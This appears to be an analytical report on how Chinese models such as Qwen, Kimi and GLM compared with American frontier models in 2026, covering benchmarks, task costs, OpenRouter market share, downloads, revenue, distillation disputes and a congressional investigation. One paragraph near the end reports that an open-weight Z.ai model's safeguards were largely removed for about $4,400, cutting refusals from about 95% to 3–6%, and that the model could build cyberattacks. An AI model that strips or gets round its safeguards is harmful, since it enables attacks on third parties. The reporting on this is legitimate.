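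The number of tasks also limits how precise the scores are. If the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are a fair sample of such work, a score of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, so the table can't establish whether GPT-5.5, Max-Preview or Plus was best at it. For a score of about 70% on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the margin is more than 9 points.

### The lead on the Artificial Analysis index

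Artificial Analysis tested all six models itself. Its Intelligence Index in April was a weighted average of ten tests, which OpenAI lists. The tests cover command-line work, scientific programming, professional tasks, customer service, following instructions, long texts, factual knowledge and difficult questions in science and other fields.

The table gives scores on the April version of the index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the 7 June ranking, and a site that copies OpenRouter's listings gives the Qwen models' scores.

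| Model | Index score | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | – | MEO Advisors |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 2.9 | MEO Advisors |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 51.8 | 8.4 | Copy of OpenRouter's listing |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50 | About 10 | Copy of OpenRouter's listing |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.8 | 14.4 | Copy of OpenRouter's listing |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43.5 | 16.7 | Copy of OpenRouter's listing |

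Both American models were clearly ahead of all four Qwen models, and Alibaba didn't have the best Chinese model either. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro both scored 54, six points behind GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

An average can hide large differences on individual tests. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, Plus scored 97.7% and Max-Preview 95.9%. Nobody can lead by much on a test that Alibaba's models had nearly mastered. The gaps were much larger on the hardest tests:

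| Test | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Three leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard: difficult command-line tasks | 61% | 43.9% | 43–46% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: very hard questions from many fields | 44% | 28.9% | 34–36% |
| CritPt: research-level physics | 27% | No score found | 4–12% |

The three open-weight models are Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 2.9% on CritPt, according to OpenRouter. On Terminal-Bench Hard, GPT-5.5 was 17 points ahead of Max-Preview, the same lead as in the companies' own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. GPT-5.5 was therefore much better at command-line work, and the near tie on SWE-bench Pro is a poor guide to how the models compared at programming in general.

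The index also gives a rough idea of how many months Alibaba was behind. A year earlier, the best model of any kind had scored 35, so the top score had risen 25 points in 12 months, or about two a month. At that pace, Max-Preview was about four months behind GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6 was about three months behind it.

In April, the US government's AI testing centre estimated a longer delay of about eight months between the leading American systems and DeepSeek's newest model, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. If that model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had about the same index score as Max-Preview. The two estimates use different tests, and a set with more hard problems would show a larger gap.

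Mikhail Doroshenko, who combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, also found a clear American lead. In his April ranking, GPT-5.5 has 2,022 points on its high setting and Opus 4.7 has 2,003. Max-Preview, Alibaba's best model, comes just below Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.6, which has 1,935 points and was released ten weeks earlier. If these ratings work like chess ratings, GPT-5.5 would beat Max-Preview on about 62% of tests.

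People who compared web pages made by different models saw less of a difference between Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. On 26 April, Opus 4.7 had 1,565 points on Arena's web development ranking and Kimi K2.6 had 1,529, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*. With a 36-point gap, voters would prefer Opus 4.7's page about 55% of the time.

All these comparisons leave out Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. That was 13.5 points above Opus 4.7 and 20.5 above Max-Preview. Including it makes the American lead larger than it was among the models on the market.

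### What one programming job cost

Programming agents read far more than they write, so the table shows what a long job with 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost without caching. For Plus, it includes both Alibaba Cloud's list price and the discounted price on OpenRouter.

| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus on OpenRouter | $0.65 | $0.10 | $0.75 |
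| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $0.76 | $0.11 | $0.87 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus at list price | $1.00 | $0.15 | $1.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $1.20 | $0.18 | $1.38 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | $2.60 | $0.39 | $2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10.00 | $1.25 | $11.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | $10.00 | $1.50 | $11.50 |

Opus 4.7 cost 15 times as much as Plus at OpenRouter's price and about ten times as much at the list price.

Caching lowers both bills by a similar percentage. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the job would cost about $0.22 on Plus at OpenRouter's price and $3.15 on Opus 4.7, excluding any charge for storing the text. Opus would still cost 14 times as much, but choosing Plus would save $2.93 instead of $10.50.

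The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same work. GPT-5.5 costs slightly more than Opus 4.7 in the table, but Artificial Analysis found it about 30% cheaper for the full set of index tests when both models ran at their highest effort settings. At its low setting, GPT-5.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 without reasoning, for about $500 instead of $1,000.

Alibaba's models can use a lot of tokens, as Qwen3.7-Max later did in the same firm's tests. But at April's prices, even if Plus had needed three times as many tokens as Opus 4.7, the job would have cost $2.24, a fifth of what it cost with Opus 4.7.

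### What one solved task cost

A customer cares more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of an attempt. Someone also has to check each attempt, and that person's time may cost more than the model. If the customer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is:

cost per solved task = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

At a success rate of 50%, for example, a task takes two attempts on average, so the customer pays for the model and the check twice.

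The next table uses illustrative, unmeasured success rates of 50% per attempt for Plus and 65% for Opus 4.7. The model costs are $0.75 for Plus and $11.25 for Opus 4.7, both without caching.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Cost per solved task, Plus | Cost per solved task, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 | $17.31 |
| $10 | $21.50 | $32.69 |
| $34 | $69.50 | $69.62 |
| $60 | $121.50 | $109.62 |

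Plus is cheaper than Opus if checking a change costs less than about $34, or about 20 minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. That favours Plus for a small website change, which might take five minutes to check, and Opus for a payment system change, which could take an hour.

The break-even point depends heavily on the success rates. If Plus succeeded 40% of the time and Opus still 65%, the break-even point would fall to about $16. Using the companies' SWE-bench Pro scores as success rates would raise it to about $76, though those scores probably overstate Plus's ability.

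Caching also changes the break-even point a lot. With nine-tenths of the input cached and success rates of 50% and 65%, Plus is cheaper only if a check costs less than about $9.50, which is less than six minutes of the programmer's time. When a person has to review the work, the model is a small part of the total cost, so the 15-fold price difference matters less than it seems.

Automatic tests can make checking almost free, and then Plus wins easily. But the tests don't catch every mistake, and the formula leaves out the cost of the ones they miss.

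The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that has failed a task twice may fail it every time. A customer could try Plus first and give Opus only the tasks Plus fails. By October, GitHub was selling Copilot Fusion, which combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a similar way. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming index at half the cost per task.

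### Running a model on one's own computer

Noqta's *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B Beats a 397B Model on Coding Benchmarks* relays a report that an engineer used the 27B model for eight hours on two older graphics cards. The electricity reportedly cost less than $4, for work that would otherwise have cost about $142. The electricity figure is plausible, since a card that draws 600 watts, as Ellis's did, uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, which costs about $1 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $142 figure is harder to assess without knowing which model and how many tokens it covers.

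The hardware is the main expense. Ellis's company paid about $12,000 for its card. Leaving out electricity, the card would pay for itself after about 1,070 of the example jobs if it replaced Opus 4.7 and the 27B model did the jobs equally well. If it replaced renting the same 27B model from Alibaba, it would take about 8,700 jobs. At the card's basic speed of 67 tokens per second, writing the output for those 8,700 jobs one after another would take 75 days of nonstop use.

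Buying a card just to avoid Alibaba's charges therefore makes sense only for heavy users. The calculation is different for a developer who already owns a good laptop, or a company that won't send its data to an outside service.

### How the lead changed by August

Alibaba nearly caught up with Opus 4.7 in five weeks. Qwen3.7-Max, released on 20 May, scored 56.6 on the April version of the index, less than a point below Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May, scored 61.4.

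| Date (2026) | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 | Qwen3.7-Max, 57 | 5 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |

Scores from different months aren't always comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises the index. Opus 4.8 had 61 points in June and 56 in July. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3.6 Max Preview* later listed that model at only 28 points, although the model hadn't changed. The gap within each row is more reliable, but a point may be harder to gain on a later version of the index.

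Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July, made the largest difference. It entered the index in third place, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It beat both on Arena's test of building web pages. Axios wrote that China had "erased" America's lead.

That was an exaggeration. Fable 5 still led by three points on the index and by 92 points in a comparison of professional work. If the ratings in that comparison work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win about 63% of the time. But Kimi K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until June. Judged by the index, Moonshot was weeks behind Anthropic rather than many months.

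Kimi K3 was also much more expensive than the Chinese models from April. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the example job would cost $6.75, nine times as much as on Qwen3.6-Plus and only 40% less than on Opus 4.7.

Artificial Analysis found that the average index task cost $0.94 on Kimi K3, $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 on Fable 5. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the technology specialist Alvin Graylin said the small remaining difference in ability wasn't worth paying "10 to 20 times more" for, which is a larger ratio than the measured costs support for Kimi K3.

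Some American models were cheaper than Chinese models of similar ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the same index score as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but they cost $0.21 and $0.26 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32.

Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58 on the index in August, two points behind Kimi K3 and one ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It scored 51.3% on a test of simulated bank customers' requests, the highest of any model and up from 20.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus. But it generated more tokens than its rivals, so it cost $1.13 per task, about 30% more than Kimi K3. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point lower and cost $0.40.

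The smaller Qwen3.8-27B may have been the more surprising result. It scored 52 points, level with GPT-5.6 Luna, as Willison notes, and above Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's flagship in May, which scored 47 on the August index.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials argued that Chinese labs had caught up partly by copying competitors' models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A lab may distill its own models, using a large one to train a smaller one. The dispute is about labs that distill a competitor's model without permission.

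Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Alibaba isn't one of the three. OpenAI also accused Chinese labs of distilling its models, and in April the White House said China was doing this on an "industrial scale". After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged intellectual property theft, and President Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models.

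The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", DW reports. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, credited much of Kimi K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thought the model was too good for distillation to explain its performance. His view is somewhat more credible because his employer is one of the accusers.

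If each of the 16 million answers had 2,000 tokens, together they would contain 32 billion tokens. That is far too few to train a leading model from scratch, which takes trillions, but they could still be very useful in post-training, where a developer might use examples of Claude planning a job or using tools. The accusation could therefore be true even if distillation isn't the main reason for Kimi K3's quality.

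Neaher also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. If that is right, distilled models should do worse on new or private tests than on well-known public ones. Kimi K3 did well on at least one private test, Artificial Analysis' unpublished benchmark of long professional tasks, where it came second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. One result can't rule out distillation, but it is evidence that the model had learned more than how to pass public tests.

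If the Chinese labs depended heavily on distillation, they would fall further behind once they lost access to the best American models. Anthropic has since added safeguards against distillation to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A wider gap wouldn't prove the accusation, though, because Chinese labs also have less access to advanced chips, which could also widen the gap. Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks.

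### The gap in December

American companies released several stronger models in the autumn. According to Artificial Analysis and its October announcements, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of the index in late October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in November. By December the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind.

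The size of the gap still depends on the test and the lab. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat Claude Opus 5.5, while Alibaba's Qwen4-Max trailed Opus 5.5. The example job would cost about $3.23 on Qwen4-Max, slightly more than on Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and less than a third of the April price on Opus 4.7.

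## Did Chinese labs capture the market?

The idea that American companies build the strongest models while Chinese companies win the users was familiar before April 2026. In January, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) contrasted American companies, which led the hardest tests but kept tight control of their models, with Chinese companies that let anyone download theirs. In March, Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) drew a similar contrast between American companies that advertised the best technology and Chinese companies that cared less about the cutting edge.

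By summer many commentators held this view. TechInsights' *Invert the American Model* (2026) described China's price cuts as a deliberate strategy against American labs that sold premium models. Kim (2026) told Korean readers in *Don’t Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market* that Chinese labs were gaining ground while the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's best models. Another Korean columnist, 안 (2026), asked in *벤치마크 점수 3점에 30배 비용 내야하나* whether three more benchmark points were worth 30 times the cost.

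The argument is that much of the work companies give to AI doesn't need the smartest model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists routine programming, summaries, data extraction and customer service as examples. Several models do such work well enough, so buyers choose a cheap one, and the cheap ones are mostly Chinese. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using a top model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods." On this view, American labs are left with a small market for expensive models.

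All of that could be true and Chinese labs could still earn very little, because a lab can handle most of the text without receiving most of the money. Whether they captured the market therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | Who was ahead in 2026 | Market it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Chinese labs, clearly so from May | Developers who compare models and can switch at any time |
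| Downloads | Chinese labs, above all Alibaba | Models with open weights |
| Revenue from models | American labs | Paid access to models |
| Chatbot users | No direct comparison, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve mainland China | Consumers |
| Use inside companies | Unknown, because downloaded models leave few traces | Business software |

### Traffic on OpenRouter

Most claims about Chinese market share in 2026 are based on data from OpenRouter, which gives more than 5 million developers access to over 400 models, according to *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*. A developer can use the same account to send one request to Claude and the next to Qwen, without signing a contract with Anthropic or Alibaba.

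From 30 March to 5 April, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's ranking handled 12.96 trillion tokens, more than four times the American models' 3.03 trillion, according to GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026). The six most-used models were all Chinese, and Chinese models were ahead for the fifth week in a row.

These two figures add up to 16 trillion of the 27 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled that week. The other 11 trillion went to models outside the ranking. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) describes a similar comparison in March of the nine most-used models. If the April ranking was the same length, it compared six Chinese models with three American ones. American labs whose customers spread their work over many versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini would do badly in such a ranking.

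If all the unranked tokens went to American models, the American total would be 14 trillion, slightly more than the Chinese total. That is very unlikely, since some of the smaller models must have been Chinese. But the four-to-one ratio applies only to the top of the ranking, not to the whole platform.

Free access also inflated the Chinese total. The two free versions of Qwen3.6-Plus accounted for 6.24 trillion of the 12.96 trillion tokens that the ranked Chinese models handled that week. The other ranked Chinese models handled 6.72 trillion, still more than twice the American figure.

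Later figures suggest that Chinese models did take the lead across OpenRouter as a whole. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* gives the major Chinese models about 10% of the platform's tokens in early January and 36% in late April. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of all tokens by May. In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens used by American firms on OpenRouter, as Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

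| Period (2026) | Chinese share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | About 10% | UK Investor Magazine |
| 30 March – 5 April | At least 48% | Calculated from GMT8 Press |
| Late April | 36% | UK Investor Magazine |
| May | About 61% | Wing |
| One week in July | 57%, among American firms only | Gordon |

The shares come from different people who may not have counted the same models, so small changes mean little. The free Qwen versions probably explain the drop in April. Leaving them out of both the Chinese total and the platform total lowers the share in the first week of April to 32%, close to the 36% at the end of the month. The Chinese labs' share had thus grown a lot since January even without Alibaba's giveaway, and it grew much more in May.

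Some of the later gains came from paid models. According to Kim, the most-used model in June was DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The consultancy Sinolytics lists it at $0.28 per million output tokens, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, 89 times as much. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) concludes that price, not capability, caused the shift. But free access continued to distort the totals. Sinolytics attributes a roughly 150% jump in weekly volume to free offers of Tencent's Hy3 and of Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia.

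In the same June ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 came fifth, just behind four Chinese models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came seventh. Developers could have switched to a far cheaper model with a one-line change, but they kept sending Opus enough work to hold that position. Evidently they thought it was worth the money for some jobs.

Alibaba had little part in the summer's success. By mid-July, Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places in the ranking, Axios reports. Qwen3.6-Plus had led it in April, but only while the model was free. Customers' switching between models helps Chinese labs compete with American ones, but it also makes it hard for any one Chinese lab to keep its customers.

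### How much of the world's use passes through OpenRouter

OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and prices, so its users are a poor sample of all AI users. A company that has settled on Claude usually buys access from Anthropic or from a cloud provider such as Amazon. People who use ChatGPT or pay a monthly fee for Claude Code don't go through OpenRouter.

UK Investor Magazine divides the market into three tiers and estimates that one of them, OpenRouter and its competitors, handles less than 10% of the world's tokens. American companies hold commanding positions in the other two. If the estimate is right, a 61% share of the OpenRouter tier is at most about 6% of the world's tokens. The magazine can only estimate the total because not all the large companies publish their traffic.

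OpenRouter also misses a lot of the use of Chinese models. People in China who use a Chinese chatbot go directly to its maker, as ChatGPT's users do. Companies that run Qwen on their own servers don't appear in OpenRouter's figures either. The Chinese share of the world's tokens could therefore be well above 6%, but OpenRouter's ranking isn't enough to determine it.

Still, the rest of the market may follow the platform. UK Investor Magazine calls it the only part of the market that works like a spot market, where buyers choose again each time, so competition on price appears there first. A large company with a yearly contract and staff trained on one tool will react more slowly. It may also react less if it values support, security reviews and a supplier it can sue.

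### Downloads

When Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April, Alibaba Cloud said that people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and that other developers had changed or further trained them to make more than 200,000 derivative models. Alibaba had an interest in reporting high numbers, but independent data also indicate that Qwen models are widely used.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, published a download count in August. Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads on the site in 2026, more than three times as many as Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million) combined, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (陈, 2026). Alibaba's own total had passed 3 billion by then, but it covers all years and includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*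 (Zhang, 2026) mistakenly gives the 3 billion as a six-month total.

Qwen's lead is part of a wider Chinese lead that began earlier. In 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new models on Hugging Face and American developers for 27.9%, according to a study described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Most of the remaining downloads were of models from individual users and international groups.

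Downloads are a rough measure of use. A test server that fetches the model at every restart adds a download each time, while a company that downloads it once and serves a million customers adds only one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also notes that adoption is inherently hard to measure because people can run open models on their own machines.

Derivative models may be better evidence of interest than downloads, because someone has to make them. By August, Qwen had 151,448 on Hugging Face and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen therefore had less than twice as many derivatives as Google, compared with almost five times as many downloads. But this count can also overstate interest, since a developer can produce a dozen compressed copies of one model in an afternoon.

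The number of derivatives matters to Alibaba even though it earns nothing from them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, their work improves the models, and the better models attract more users. For example, a developer in Brazil who trains Qwen to handle Portuguese legal documents makes it more useful to law firms there, at no cost to Alibaba.

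The leading American labs hardly compete for downloads. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 can't be downloaded because their makers never published the weights. The American companies that did publish weights mostly released much smaller models. According to 陈, the largest open model from a Chinese lab in each month of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one stayed below 130 billion in most months. China's lead in downloads is large and well documented, but Chinese labs won it mainly against Google's and Meta's free models rather than against Claude and GPT.

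### Revenue

The American labs make far more money than the Chinese labs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this to the American labs' decision to keep their models closed, which reduced their downloads but means that people have to pay to use the models.

Prices alone would make it hard for Chinese labs to catch up in revenue, even with a large lead in tokens. In the first week of April, the ranked Chinese models on OpenRouter handled more than four times as many tokens as the American ones. At $0.325 per million tokens, the price OpenRouter later charged for input to Qwen3.6-Plus, the Chinese labs would have taken in about $4.2 million that week. At $5 per million, the price of input to Opus 4.7, the American labs would have taken in about $15.2 million. Nearly half of the Chinese tokens were actually free, which lowers the Chinese figure to $2.2 million.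 These figures illustrate the effect of price and are not estimates of actual sales, because some of the American models were cheaper than Opus and caching lowers every bill.

Z.ai is a good example of a lab that won attention but little income. Its GLM-5.2 model was a success with programmers in June, and its shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July. At times investors valued the company at over $127 billion, about 1,200 times its sales for the previous year, which Gordon reports were just $106 million. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days. Investors seem to have realised that a Chinese lab could lose customers to another Chinese lab as easily as an American lab could.

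According to Gordon, Chinese companies deliberately accept low profits because they want their models to become the standard. Some of their costs are also lower. Electricity is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States, and the shortage of advanced chips has forced Chinese labs to write more efficient software. The labs can keep prices down for years if low costs explain most of the price difference, but they will have to raise prices at some point if it comes mostly from subsidies and losses.

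Open weights reduce a lab's income further. If an American company runs Qwen on rented American servers, an American cloud company gets the revenue.

### Consumer chatbots

Consumers are mostly a separate market. In April, Gordon (2026) reported in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 100 million daily users. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Doubao's rivals there are other Chinese apps. Its success doesn't show that people prefer Chinese models when they have a choice.

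A Chinese chatbot was briefly popular with American consumers. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* notes that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded on the US App Store soon after the release of its R1 model in early 2025. That ranking counts new downloads over a short period, so an app that most people already have can fall behind a newcomer without losing users.

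Low prices, the main argument for a Chinese victory, also matter less to consumers. A programmer's agent may read millions of tokens a day, so a lower price per token saves real money. But most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe pay nothing or a fixed monthly fee, so they would save nothing by switching to a model with cheaper tokens.

### Chinese models inside American companies

The News repeats an estimate that around 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models. The figure is weak because the article doesn't attribute it to anyone, and "use" could mean anything from building a product on Qwen to trying it once.

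The evidence about particular companies is better, and most of it comes from a congressional investigation. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Commentators expected companies to choose cheap models for simple, repetitive, high-volume jobs like these.

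Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name, by further training a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor's customers had been using Chinese technology without knowing it, so a survey of them would not have revealed it.

The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. That implies a minimum of $125,000 in total spending, a small sum for a company of its size, though the real total may be much higher. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, told *Fortune* that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made a stronger claim. He wrote in June that Coinbase had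 halved its spending on AI by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM.

Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models but had not paid the developers anything. Both companies downloaded the weights and ran them without using the developers' servers. Airbnb ran them on the servers of American providers.

### The House chairmen's report

Two US House committees opened the investigation on 29 April, six days after the release of GPT-5.5, with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They added DoorDash in July. The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their findings on 20 November.

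The chairmen accept much of the commentators' argument. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) write that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the main open-model website over the past year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

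The chairmen fear that AI will repeat what happened with Chinese network equipment. American phone companies bought cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE despite a warning from Congress in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think the models will be harder to find than the equipment, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product.

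Composer 2 supports the claim that the models are hard to find, but the claim that they are hard to replace is less convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model doesn't require physical work, as replacing equipment on a phone mast does. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers depends on Alibaba only for future versions.

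Those future versions may come on worse terms. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. They also call the low prices partly artificial, because the leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and receive support from state funds and subsidised computing. If so, Chinese labs gained some of their 2026 market share through artificially low prices, and may lose it once the support ends.

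The report has also weakened the first half of the commentators' reading, that America builds the strongest models. In September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, which the chairmen call by its older name, Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier. Removing most of the Chinese model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%.

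The chairmen attribute much of this progress to distillation. They cite an 8 September advisory in which three US security agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had copied American models on an industrial scale. The agencies have sources that Anthropic and OpenAI lack, and they don't sell competing models, so their conclusion adds weight to the companies' accusations. But they work for a government in open rivalry with China, and outsiders can't check their classified evidence.

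The investigation can't establish how common Chinese models are in American business, because the chairmen chose three companies that were likely to be using them, and describe the three as illustrative. The chairmen had also made up their minds before they received any documents. When they announced the investigation, they said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). The facts the companies supplied about themselves are the most reliable part of the report. Airbnb told *Fortune* that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models.

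The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, government contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want suppliers to list the AI models in their products. Their call for a national effort to build American open-weight models implicitly admits that a ban alone would leave companies without a good substitute. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks the report is most valuable for its account of what America risks by not competing seriously in cheap open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

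### Cheaper and more open American models

American companies began competing at the lower end of the market months before the chairmen published their report. OpenAI divided GPT-5.6 into three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and cut the price of Luna, the smallest, by 80%. That brought it close to Chinese prices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Value-for-Money AI Reshapes Competitive Landscape*. Google put more effort into its light and fast Flash models.

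Luna did the same set of tasks for less money than GLM-5.2, a Chinese model of similar ability. So the cheapest adequate model isn't necessarily Chinese, and a buyer who cares only about price has no lasting reason to stay with a Chinese lab.

The American response was weaker in open-weight models. In July Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released an open-weight model that customers can customise. Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, because more open models increase demand for its chips. SpaceXAI published the code of its programming agent, which is a harness, not a model. Four months later the best American open-weight model was still only tenth in the committees' ranking. A company like Airbnb, which wants to adapt a model and choose who runs it, had much less reason to switch than a company that only wanted cheap tokens.

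### The case for and against

The best evidence that Chinese labs captured the market is that American firms on OpenRouter sent 57% of their tokens to Chinese models in at least one week of July. These firms could buy Claude and GPT as easily as anyone and worked in the language in which those models are strongest, and their government was warning them about Chinese technology. Downloads and the adoption at Airbnb, Cursor and Coinbase fit the same pattern. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic.

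Politics helped the Chinese labs outside America. In June US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that the decision had backfired, because countries such as Singapore and India can't plan around a model that may disappear overnight. Z.ai used the opportunity to court governments that want to run a model on their own hardware. Those governments would have reason to choose open weights even if Claude cost the same.

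Against this, the measures on which Chinese labs lead leave out most of the places where people pay for AI. OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's tokens, and downloads bring in no money by themselves. American labs earn far more, have matched Chinese prices with their smaller models and could gain further if Congress adopts the chairmen's restrictions. Even the investor's forecast wouldn't necessarily ruin them. Suppose that a cheap model writes 95% of all output tokens and Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million, writes the other 5%. The division of the money depends on which cheap model it is:

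| Model that writes 95% of the tokens | Price per million output tokens | Its share of spending | Fable 5's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | 25% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 63% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 85% | 15% |

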